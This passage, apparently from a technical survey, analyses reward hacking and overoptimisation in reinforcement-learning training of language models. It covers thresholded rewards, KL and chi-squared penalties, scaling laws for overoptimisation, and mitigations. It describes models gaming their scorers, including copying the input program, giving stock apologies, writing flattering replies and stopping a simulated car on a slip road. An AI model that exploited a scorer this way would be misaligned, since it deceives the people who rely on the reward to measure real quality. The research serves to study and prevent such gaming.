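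An experiment on code shows why a continuous score may not be enough. A language model had to rewrite slow C++ programs so that they ran faster. A rewrite scored 0 if it failed any test. Otherwise its score was its speed-up, so a copy of the original program scored 1. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Training with GRPO soon led the model to copy its input. More than 98% of its outputs were then correct, but the average reward was just below 1. Training with TailRL produced an average reward of 2.92, although more of the programs failed. GRPO is designed to maximise average reward, so copying was a poor solution even by that measure. The model most likely settled on it because copying was common from the start and carried no risk of failing a test.

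The extra weight on rare, high scores could be dangerous with an unreliable scorer. In a group of eight, MaxRL pushes up a lone pass seven times as hard as it pushes up each pass when half the group passes, while for GRPO the ratio is 2.65. If the lone pass is a false positive, MaxRL therefore reinforces the mistake more strongly than GRPO does. Ramasubramanian and colleagues used rewards that, unlike a politeness classifier, were hard to fool. In the programming task, for instance, they measured speed on a simulated processor so that random variation in timing could not make a program look faster.

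### How a threshold can limit exploitation

With an unreliable scorer, losing information can be an advantage. To see why, it helps to know which policy the training loop is heading towards. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The best possible policy is

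$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To check this, take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the $\pi_0$ terms and leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Under $\pi^*$, each output's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the output's reward. Russo (2026) notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that policies of this exponential form appear in many reinforcement learning methods.

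Now suppose that 10% of the starting policy's outputs are good and 90% are bad. The scorer passes 95% of the good outputs and 5% of the bad ones:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Bad | 4.5% | 85.5% |

With a binary reward, every passing output has its probability multiplied by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$ (before dividing by $Z$), and every failing output by 1. Good and bad passes grow together, so their ratio stays at 9.5 to 4.5 however small $\beta$ becomes. Across all outputs, the good share is

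$$\frac{0.095\, e^{1/\beta} + 0.005}{0.14\, e^{1/\beta} + 0.86}.$$

This rises from 10% with no training towards 0.095/0.14, or about 68%. At that point the policy produces only passing outputs, in the same proportions relative to each other as before training. Russo calls this limit the success-conditioned policy. Developers often aim for it directly by sampling many outputs from a model, keeping those that pass and training the model to imitate them.

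A continuous score can do much worse. Suppose that good passes score 0.9 and bad passes score 1.0, perhaps because the scorer slightly prefers a flattering reply to a useful one. The ratio of good to bad passes is then

$$\frac{9.5}{4.5} \times e^{-0.1/\beta}.$$

The table shows the good share of passing outputs at the optimum:

| $\beta$ | Binary reward | Good 0.9, bad 1.0 | Good 1.0, bad 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
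| 1 | 68% | 66% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 44% | 85% |
| 0.04 | 68% | 15% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 68% | 1.4% | 99.7% |

A difference of 0.1 in the score hardly matters under a strong KL penalty but dominates the result under a weak one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the effective size of the reward, so these values of $\beta$ do not translate exactly into GRPO's coefficient. In GRPO too, a small wrong preference in the score does more harm the harder the loop optimises.

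The last column shows the opposite case. If the scorer ranks passing outputs correctly and the KL penalty is weak, the continuous score removes almost all the bad passes, while under the threshold bad outputs make up nearly a third of passes. The choice therefore depends on how well the scorer ranks the outputs that pass, which overall accuracy does not measure. A designer can check this by asking people to label a few hundred passing outputs and comparing the average scores of the good and bad ones. If the bad ones score as high or higher, a threshold is safer than the continuous score.

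### Why the ratio can shift during training

The 68% in this example describes the optimum of an equation, and a real training run may end up well above or below it.

One reason is that common outputs gain probability faster than rare ones. In the simplest policy, which has one adjustable number for each output, the average update to that number is proportional to the output's current probability times its advantage. Suppose the good passes are 95 different replies, each with a probability of 0.1%, and the bad passes are all one stock apology with a probability of 4.5%. The number for the apology then grows 45 times as fast as the number for any one good reply. In theory the KL penalty would eventually restore the original ratio, but with a small $\beta$ this could take far longer than the run.

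The apology can also become more common by chance. A group of eight outputs may happen to include it and no good reply, and the update then makes it more likely in later groups. A binary reward doesn't correct this drift, because it gives every passing output the same score.

A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt. Learning to write a useful reply to a complaint about a late parcel may help it little with billing errors, but the apology works equally well for both. Each prompt on which the apology passes can make it more likely on all the others. This effect tends to favour exploits over good answers, because the same exploit often works on every prompt. Deng and colleagues included an effect of this kind in their simulator of reward hacking, described in the previous section.

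All of these effects are weaker if few bad outputs pass. Raising the threshold may achieve that, but it also leaves the policy fewer passes to learn from.

### Thresholds that are too low or too high

The position of the threshold affects how many groups all pass or all fail, and so contribute nothing to the update. If each output passes with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ outputs with probability

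$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 64 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 99% | 92.3% | 52.6% |

If the threshold is too low, almost everything passes and the reward doesn't push the policy to improve. The *Pokémon Red* agent that stood watching animated water had this problem. If the threshold is too high, every output fails in nearly every group, and most of the computing time produces no learning. MaxRL has the same problem because it also gives every output in such a group an advantage of zero.

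Pass rates usually differ a lot between prompts, so an average can be misleading. If the policy always passes on half of the prompts and never passes on the other half, the average is 50%, which looks healthy, but no group provides a learning signal. The share of groups with mixed results is a better measure to track. A reward stuck at zero may have a simpler cause than a strict threshold. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends checking the variation within groups, the code that extracts the answer and the reward for correct formatting.

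A loop with a binary reward therefore learns mostly from prompts on which the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) found a similar pattern in Chicago public schools after the No Child Left Behind Act began to hold schools responsible for the share of pupils who reached a set standard in tests. They compared fifth-grade pupils with an earlier year group who had similar third-grade scores but took the fifth-grade test before the new rules applied. Reading and mathematics scores were higher than the earlier group's for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest pupils. They found much the same after a school district reform in 1996. They suggested that teachers had shifted their attention towards pupils near the passing standard. In a training loop, the arithmetic of group averages has a similar effect without anyone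 choosing it.

A continuous score can provide a training signal when all the replies in a group would pass the threshold or all would fail, but it may also amplify noise. Suppose four replies score 0.91, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.93. The differences may be noise, but GRPO divides them by a standard deviation of about 0.007, so the top reply gets an advantage of +1.41 and the bottom one −1.41. A threshold at 0.8 would have given all four an advantage of zero.

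Partial credit doesn't guarantee learning either. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained small models to find the shortest path through a maze and gave them some reward for ending near the goal. The weakest starting model found a shortest path in about one attempt in ten thousand. Each training step included 16 attempts at each of 256 mazes, so the model succeeded roughly once every two steps. GRPO did not learn reliably from such weak starting points, while TailRL did, presumably because it gave those rare successes more weight. When the starting model succeeded more often, the methods performed similarly.

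### A test of four similarity thresholds

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the threshold on a similarity reward. The model had to work out a user's taste in films by asking which of two films the user preferred, and it then described that taste as a list of numbers. The reward was 1 if the cosine similarity between this list and the user's true preferences exceeded the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

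The researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters at four thresholds, using PPO. They also tried adding their own method, T³, which cuts a training conversation short once the model has stopped making progress. The table gives the percentage of final answers that counted as successes:

| Threshold | PPO | PPO with T³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.33 | 63.00 |
| 0.88 | 42.00 | 49.00 |
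| 0.90 | 33.67 | 37.67 |
| 0.95 | 4.33 | 3.67 |

Success is measured as the share of answers above a similarity cut-off, and that cut-off appears to rise with the training threshold. If it does, each row uses a harder test than the one before, and even a single policy with no further training would score lower at 0.95 than at 0.85. The lower success rates at stricter thresholds therefore don't show that those thresholds produce worse policies, or that 0.85 is the best one.

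Zou and colleagues conclude that thresholds between 0.85 and 0.90 work well. They attribute the result at 0.95 to the rarity of successes, which leaves PPO too little to learn from. This is plausible, because T³ added 4 to 8 points at the three lower thresholds but nothing at 0.95, as one would expect if successes were very rare there. At 0.88, by contrast, the model succeeded 23.67% of the time before any training, which left plenty of groups with mixed outcomes to learn from. Comparing the thresholds properly would require scoring all four policies at the same cut-offs, as in the box-drawing experiment.

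Another experiment in the same paper did keep the measure fixed, so its scores can be compared. The model had to solve a puzzle by asking yes-or-no questions, and training cut a conversation short when a new question was too similar to an earlier one. The researchers tried similarity thresholds of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96, and scored the final solution by how many words it shared with the correct one. The scores were 39.44, 38.81 and 37.93, compared with 36.46 without the rule, which suggests that the exact threshold made only a modest difference. However, this threshold controlled when a conversation ended, not which answers earned a reward.

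### When a high threshold rewards luck

In some tasks the score depends partly on chance. A game-playing agent's return, the total points it collects in an episode, can vary even if the agent plays the same way each time. Developers often define success as a return above some threshold. Russo studied a procedure that trains the policy to imitate only the successful episodes, and worked out when using a threshold helps and when it does harm.

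He starts with a binary label that preserves the true objective. If returns run from 0 to 1, an episode with a return of 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7. The chance of success then equals the expected return, so imitating successes cannot lower the average return. But progress may be extremely slow. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The two actions appear almost equally often among the successes, so one round of imitation raises the success rate only from 0.5 to 0.50005.

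A threshold can speed this up by making the actions look more different. Russo compares the improvement in the true objective from the two kinds of label:

$$\frac{\text{improvement with a threshold}}{\text{improvement with faithful labels}} = \frac{\text{CV}_{\text{threshold}}}{\text{CV}_{\text{faithful}}} \times \text{correlation}.$$

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their mean. It measures how sharply the label separates the actions. The correlation measures how well the actions' advantages under the threshold agree with their true advantages. A threshold is worthwhile if it separates the actions much more sharply and still favours the right ones.

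His illustration has 100 slot-machine arms, which the policy at first pulls equally often. One arm is steady and usually pays close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but they are volatile, with most payments near 0 or 1. His volatile arms differ slightly from one another. Giving all of them the distribution in the middle of his range makes the effect easy to calculate. The average payment before training is 0.504, and one round of imitation changes it as follows:

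| Definition of success | Steady arm succeeds | Volatile arm succeeds | New average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 90% | 50% | 0.507 |
| Payment above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 0.512 |
| Payment above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 improves the policy 2.6 times as much as the faithful label does, and the advantage compounds. After five rounds the policy pulls the steady arm about 75% of the time, compared with 16% under the faithful label. At a threshold of 0.99, the faithful label does better. The steady arm almost never pays that much, while the volatile arms sometimes do, so imitation moves the policy towards the worse arms. The policy then clears the threshold more often while its average payment falls.

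Even if a scorer always gives the same text the same score, a very high threshold can reward a risky way of writing. A model that guesses boldly might produce a few near-perfect answers and many poor ones, while a careful model's answers are nearly all good. If only near-perfect answers clear the threshold, the bold model is rewarded more often. Before choosing a strict threshold, a designer should check whether the outputs that clear it come from prompts the model generally handles well or are isolated successes among many failures.

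### Keeping the score above the threshold

It is also possible to ignore differences among poor outputs and still reward improvement among adequate ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, did this when training a language model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Their reward depends on the cosine similarity $s$ between the embeddings of an output and a reference text:

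$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \leq \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s > \tau. \end{cases}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.6, outputs with similarities of 0.3 and 0.55 both get a reward of 0, while 0.7 gets 0.25 and 0.9 gets 0.75. The researchers first trained the model on 5,000 examples with supervised learning. They then set $\tau$ to match the minimum quality it had reached, so that reinforcement learning would reward only improvement beyond that level.

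The rescaling enlarges the differences between scores above the threshold, by a factor of 2.5 when $\tau$ is 0.6. If the loop uses the raw reward, this has the same effect on those differences as a smaller $\beta$. Under GRPO, it has no effect in a group whose outputs all clear the threshold, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

This kind of reward keeps outputs above the threshold in the scorer's order, even where that order is wrong. In the earlier example, good passes scored 0.9 and bad passes 1.0. Rescaling from a threshold of 0.5 would widen the gap from 0.1 to 0.2, and at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the share of passes that are good would fall from 44% to 22%.

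Zhang and colleagues' threshold could not stop an exploit in which outputs mixed Tibetan and Chinese. Their embedding model understood both languages, so a mixed output could still be close in meaning to the reference. They added a separate reward for staying in one language, which a program checked from the script. With this check, training raised the average similarity of the translations from 0.5593 to 0.7164. They compared rewards that combined similarity, word overlap and the language check in different ways, but they did not vary the threshold, so its contribution is unknown.

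A designer who distrusts the scorer's highest ratings can cap the reward instead of setting a minimum score. For example, the reward could equal the score up to 0.9 and stay at 0.9 for anything higher. Improving a reply from 0.5 to 0.8 would still increase the reward, which it would not do under a binary reward with a threshold at 0.9. But moving from 0.9 to 1.0 would add nothing, so the bad passes in the earlier example would lose their advantage and the good share would stay at 68%. The designer can use the labelled sample of high-scoring outputs to find the score above which people's ratings stop improving, and set the cap there.

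## Deciding how far to optimise

Even with a well-chosen scorer and threshold, training for long enough can undo the earlier gains. True quality often rises, levels off and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

### Why quality rises and then falls

Random error in the scorer does not explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing outputs with high scores then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, an output that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but outputs with higher scores are still better on average.

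Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and attribute the fall mainly to the scorer's errors on unfamiliar outputs, described earlier. For example, if longer answers are better among ordinary outputs, the scorer learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

Such an error does little damage at first because the starting policy rarely exploits it. Suppose 90% of the starting policy's replies are poor and score 0, and 9.9% are useful and score 1. The other 0.1% exploit the error and score 1.5 but are worthless to the customer. The table applies the formula for the KL-regularised optimum from the previous section to this example. A smaller $\beta$ means more optimisation.

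| $\beta$ | Poor | Useful | Exploit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 44.3% | 1.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 5.2% | 84.4% | 10.4% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.50 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces poor replies with useful ones. Once few poor replies remain, it replaces useful replies with ones that exploit the metric. The average score rises throughout, so it can't show when this change happens.

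### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality through many training runs would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies and recorded the gold model's scores.

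They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-*n* changes no parameters, but the chosen answers still follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary output. Their KL divergence from it is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

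With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the improvement in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ how quickly the scorer's errors erode the gain. Each method has its own values. For best-of-*n* with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the formula gives:

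| Answers sampled, *n* | KL | $d$ | Improvement in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Quality peaks at 147 answers per prompt, and sampling 22,000 gives no better result than sampling six.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher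 than that of the sponge answer.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a KL limit found with one method does not apply to the other.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much it helps to retrain the reward model during a run. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same after each retraining and the distances add up, splitting the run into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $b\,d \log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

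### What later work confirms and revises

The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the pattern has held up in later tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's preferences were used to measure quality. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

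Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $a$ and $b$ depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the greatest gain that the data can support. With a KL limit of $K$ and a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons, they prove in a simplified setting that

$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

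where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses and $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt.

Both terms come from the fact that the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. A KL limit of $K$ allows choosing roughly the best of $e^K$ responses. The data impose a second limit, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about others. Raising $K$ past $\log(pM)$ therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data justifies raising $K$ by only about 2.3.

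To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Returns therefore clearly diminish fast, but the data hardly distinguish between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ was slightly clearer with the larger proxies.

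A designer cannot use the rule to decide where to stop a particular run, since $p$ is unknown in practice. The rule also describes the best possible use of the data, so under the rule the gain levels off beyond the limit instead of falling as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by choosing among or reweighting existing responses, without training a policy, and their labels came from a model.

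### Sudden drops in true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that the decline can also be abrupt, so it may be harder to foresee than the smooth curves suggest. Their nine flawed rewards, mentioned earlier, covered four simulated tasks: driving autonomous cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*.

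Their main measure of capability was the size of the policy's network, which they varied by two to four orders of magnitude. They also varied the precision of the cars' acceleration, the amount of testing in the epidemic and the length of training in *Riverraid*. Greater capability often led to a lower true reward. In *Riverraid*, for example, a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement rose with the true reward early in training, but further training lowered the true reward.

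In four of the five cases of reward hacking, the true reward fell suddenly as the networks grew. One traffic task rewarded average speed, although the true objective was a short commute. Small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the slip road instead. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose, but the stopped car's passengers never finished their commute. In the epidemic task, the proxy left out political cost, and larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see any sign of infection.

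These jumps appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, not between steps within a run, so they are most relevant to a designer who tests a loop on a small model before applying it to a large one. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at nearly the same KL. However, they compared only two sizes, and both models could already write fluently, whereas Pan and colleagues' smallest networks probably lacked the skill to carry out the exploit.

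### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit optimisation is to end the run early or keep an earlier version of the policy. The cost is whatever improvement would still have come. Under Gao and colleagues' formulas, this cost depends only on how far the run stops from its best point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the improvement is $b\,d^*$. A run that ends at $c$ times that distance keeps a fraction

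$$\frac{R_{\text{RL}}(c\,d^*)}{R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)} = c\,(1 - \log c)$$

of the greatest possible improvement, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. For best-of-*n*, the fraction is $c\,(2 - c)$.

| Distance as a multiple of the best | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 0% |

Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in Gao and colleagues' runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Stopping after half the ideal number of steps would then lose about 15% of the improvement, and training for twice the ideal number would lose about 39%. A designer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early rather than late. The formula is unreliable for very short runs, though, because its slope is infinite at the start. The designer also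 needs an independent measurement to find the peak, because the proxy reward doesn't show where it is. The next section covers this measurement.

### Penalising the KL divergence

Gao and colleagues tried KL penalties of several strengths. At any given KL, the gold score was about the same with or without a penalty, but the proxy score was higher with one and therefore more misleading. The penalty acted like early stopping and gave up the same amount of improvement. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

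Another weakness of the usual KL penalty in tasks with many steps is that it compares the policies' choices in each situation but not where those choices lead. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the original at each step stays close to it by this measure, but the small differences add up and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

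*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) suggests comparing the states and actions that the trained policy visits with those that a base policy visits. The base policy might be the behaviour of ordinary human drivers. The paper counts a proxy as reasonable, or *r-correlated*, if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the base policy's states and actions. The proxy is *hackable* if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

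*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, which requires only that the proxy rank some pair of policies wrongly. The definition also helps to explain why Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even with proxies that correlated strongly with the true reward. A correlation measured on familiar behaviour provides no evidence about states that this behaviour rarely reaches, such as a car parked indefinitely on a slip road.

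Laidlaw and colleagues measure the shift in visited states with the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence. If $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ is the same for the base policy, then

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Behaviour that becomes 100 times as common counts as 99 in the $\chi^2$ average but only about 4.6 in the KL average, so the $\chi^2$ penalty is much larger for behaviour that used to be rare.

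They prove a minimum for the improvement in true reward:

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

with both gains in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If the same proxy gain came with a $\chi^2$ of 4, the minimum is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. A stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. Estimating $r$ requires some true ratings of the base policy's behaviour.

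The researchers tested the penalties on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks, on a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and on a language model with a larger reward model as its true objective. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
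|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. The $\chi^2$ penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement available from the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 11% in the epidemic task. The base policy in the epidemic task was far from the best one, so staying near it ruled out most of the possible improvement. The KL penalty on actions produced no improvement in the insulin task.

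For a language model that writes a single answer, penalising visited states is the same as penalising outputs, so only the switch from KL to $\chi^2$ makes a difference. The gain of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the other tasks, the method needs a second network that learns to distinguish the two policies' states. The scores for every penalty are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported results at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward.

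### Reducing the weight of doubtful updates

Penalties on distance apply to good and bad changes alike. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) instead look for individual outputs that the scorer may get wrong. They focus on the sign of the advantage, because the wrong sign makes a bad output more likely.

Many reward models turn an output into a list of features and then compute the score as a weighted sum. The researchers calculate how much the weights would have to change before the advantage of output $j$ changed sign:

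$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}.$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ is the output's features and $\bar{h}$ is the average for its group. A small $\Delta_j$ means that a slightly different reward model would have pushed the output the other way. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by

$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j},$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose two replies both have an advantage of 0.5, but the first is at a distance of 1 from the average features and the second at a distance of 4. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 0.125. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the first reply keeps 80% of its advantage and the second only 20%. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the second reply's multiplier is −0.6, so the update makes it less likely.

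Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with four other methods, including an ensemble of reward models, on summarisation and instruction-following tasks. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate under a gold reward model in most settings. Its calculation takes little compute because it uses neither extra reward models nor the original preference data. However, it probably slows learning from unusual outputs that really are better, because an output with unusual features must have a larger advantage to keep the same weight.

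SignCert-PO also depends on the reward model's errors being fragile. If the model scores flattering replies much higher than others, those replies get a large advantage and can have a large $\Delta$, in which case the method treats them as reliable. It also needs the reward model's internal features, so a designer who receives only a score from an outside service cannot use it.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

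A KL penalty is useful only if large gains in the proxy reward require large changes in the policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this condition fails when the scorer's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that errors become rare only slowly as they get larger. A policy can then raise its average score by a large amount by very occasionally producing outputs with extremely high scores, while remaining almost identical to the original policy.

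Suppose the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy exceeds $t$ with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. Its outputs scoring above $t$ contribute at least 10 to the average score. The table compares how far the new policy diverges from the starting policy in this case and in the case of a light tail, where the starting probability is $e^{-t}$.

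| $t$ | Share of extreme outputs | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | $\chi^2$, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.00015 | 100 |

With the light tail, the gain always requires a KL of about 10. With the heavy tail, the required KL shrinks towards zero as the outputs become rarer and more extreme. Since the policy hardly changes otherwise, true quality need not improve. The $\chi^2$ divergence remains large in this example, but it too would become small with a still heavier tail.

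Kwa and colleagues prove that gradually weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if true quality has no upper bound and the scorer's errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They concede that independence probably does not hold in practice. For instance, a scorer that favours long answers makes errors that depend on the same features as quality.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails. A search for inputs with extreme scores supported this. If a policy used the best input found in 1% of its outputs, the average score would rise by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain ordinary reward hacking with these models. The proof also shows only that the policies it describes exist, and training may never find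 them.

In many narrow loops the problem cannot arise, because the reward has an upper limit. If every score lies between 0 and 1, raising the average by $g$ requires a KL divergence of at least $2g^2$. But an upper limit does not rule out ordinary exploits. For example, if the original policy gave a stock apology 1% of the time, training could make it the only reply with a KL divergence of only about 4.6.

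### Errors that do no harm or even help

Kwa and colleagues' result concerns what a policy could do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which outputs actually gain probability during training. It uses a simplified policy with one prompt and exact updates, and classifies scoring errors by their effect on true reward.

Some errors are benign. If a bad output gets the wrong score but still scores below the starting policy's average, training will usually make it less likely anyway. An error also has little effect if the policy almost never produces that output.

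Other errors help by keeping the policy away from mediocre outputs. Suppose the starting policy gives a mediocre reply worth 0.5 with probability 30%, an excellent reply worth 1 with probability 1%, and otherwise a worthless one. The average is 0.16. In the simplest case, the push on each reply is its probability times its advantage:

| Reply | Accurate score | Mediocre reply scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
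| Mediocre | 0.30 × 0.34 = +0.102 | 0.30 × −0.01 = −0.003 |
| Excellent | 0.01 × 0.84 = +0.008 | 0.01 × 0.99 = +0.010 |

With accurate scores, training reinforces the mediocre reply about twelve times as strongly as the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that training can then stall near mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. The C++ task in the previous section, where GRPO settled on copying the original program, may be an example. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre reply 0, training reinforces only the excellent reply. Shang and colleagues also found that rewarding partly correct answers can impede learning when the starting policy produces them much more often than fully correct ones.

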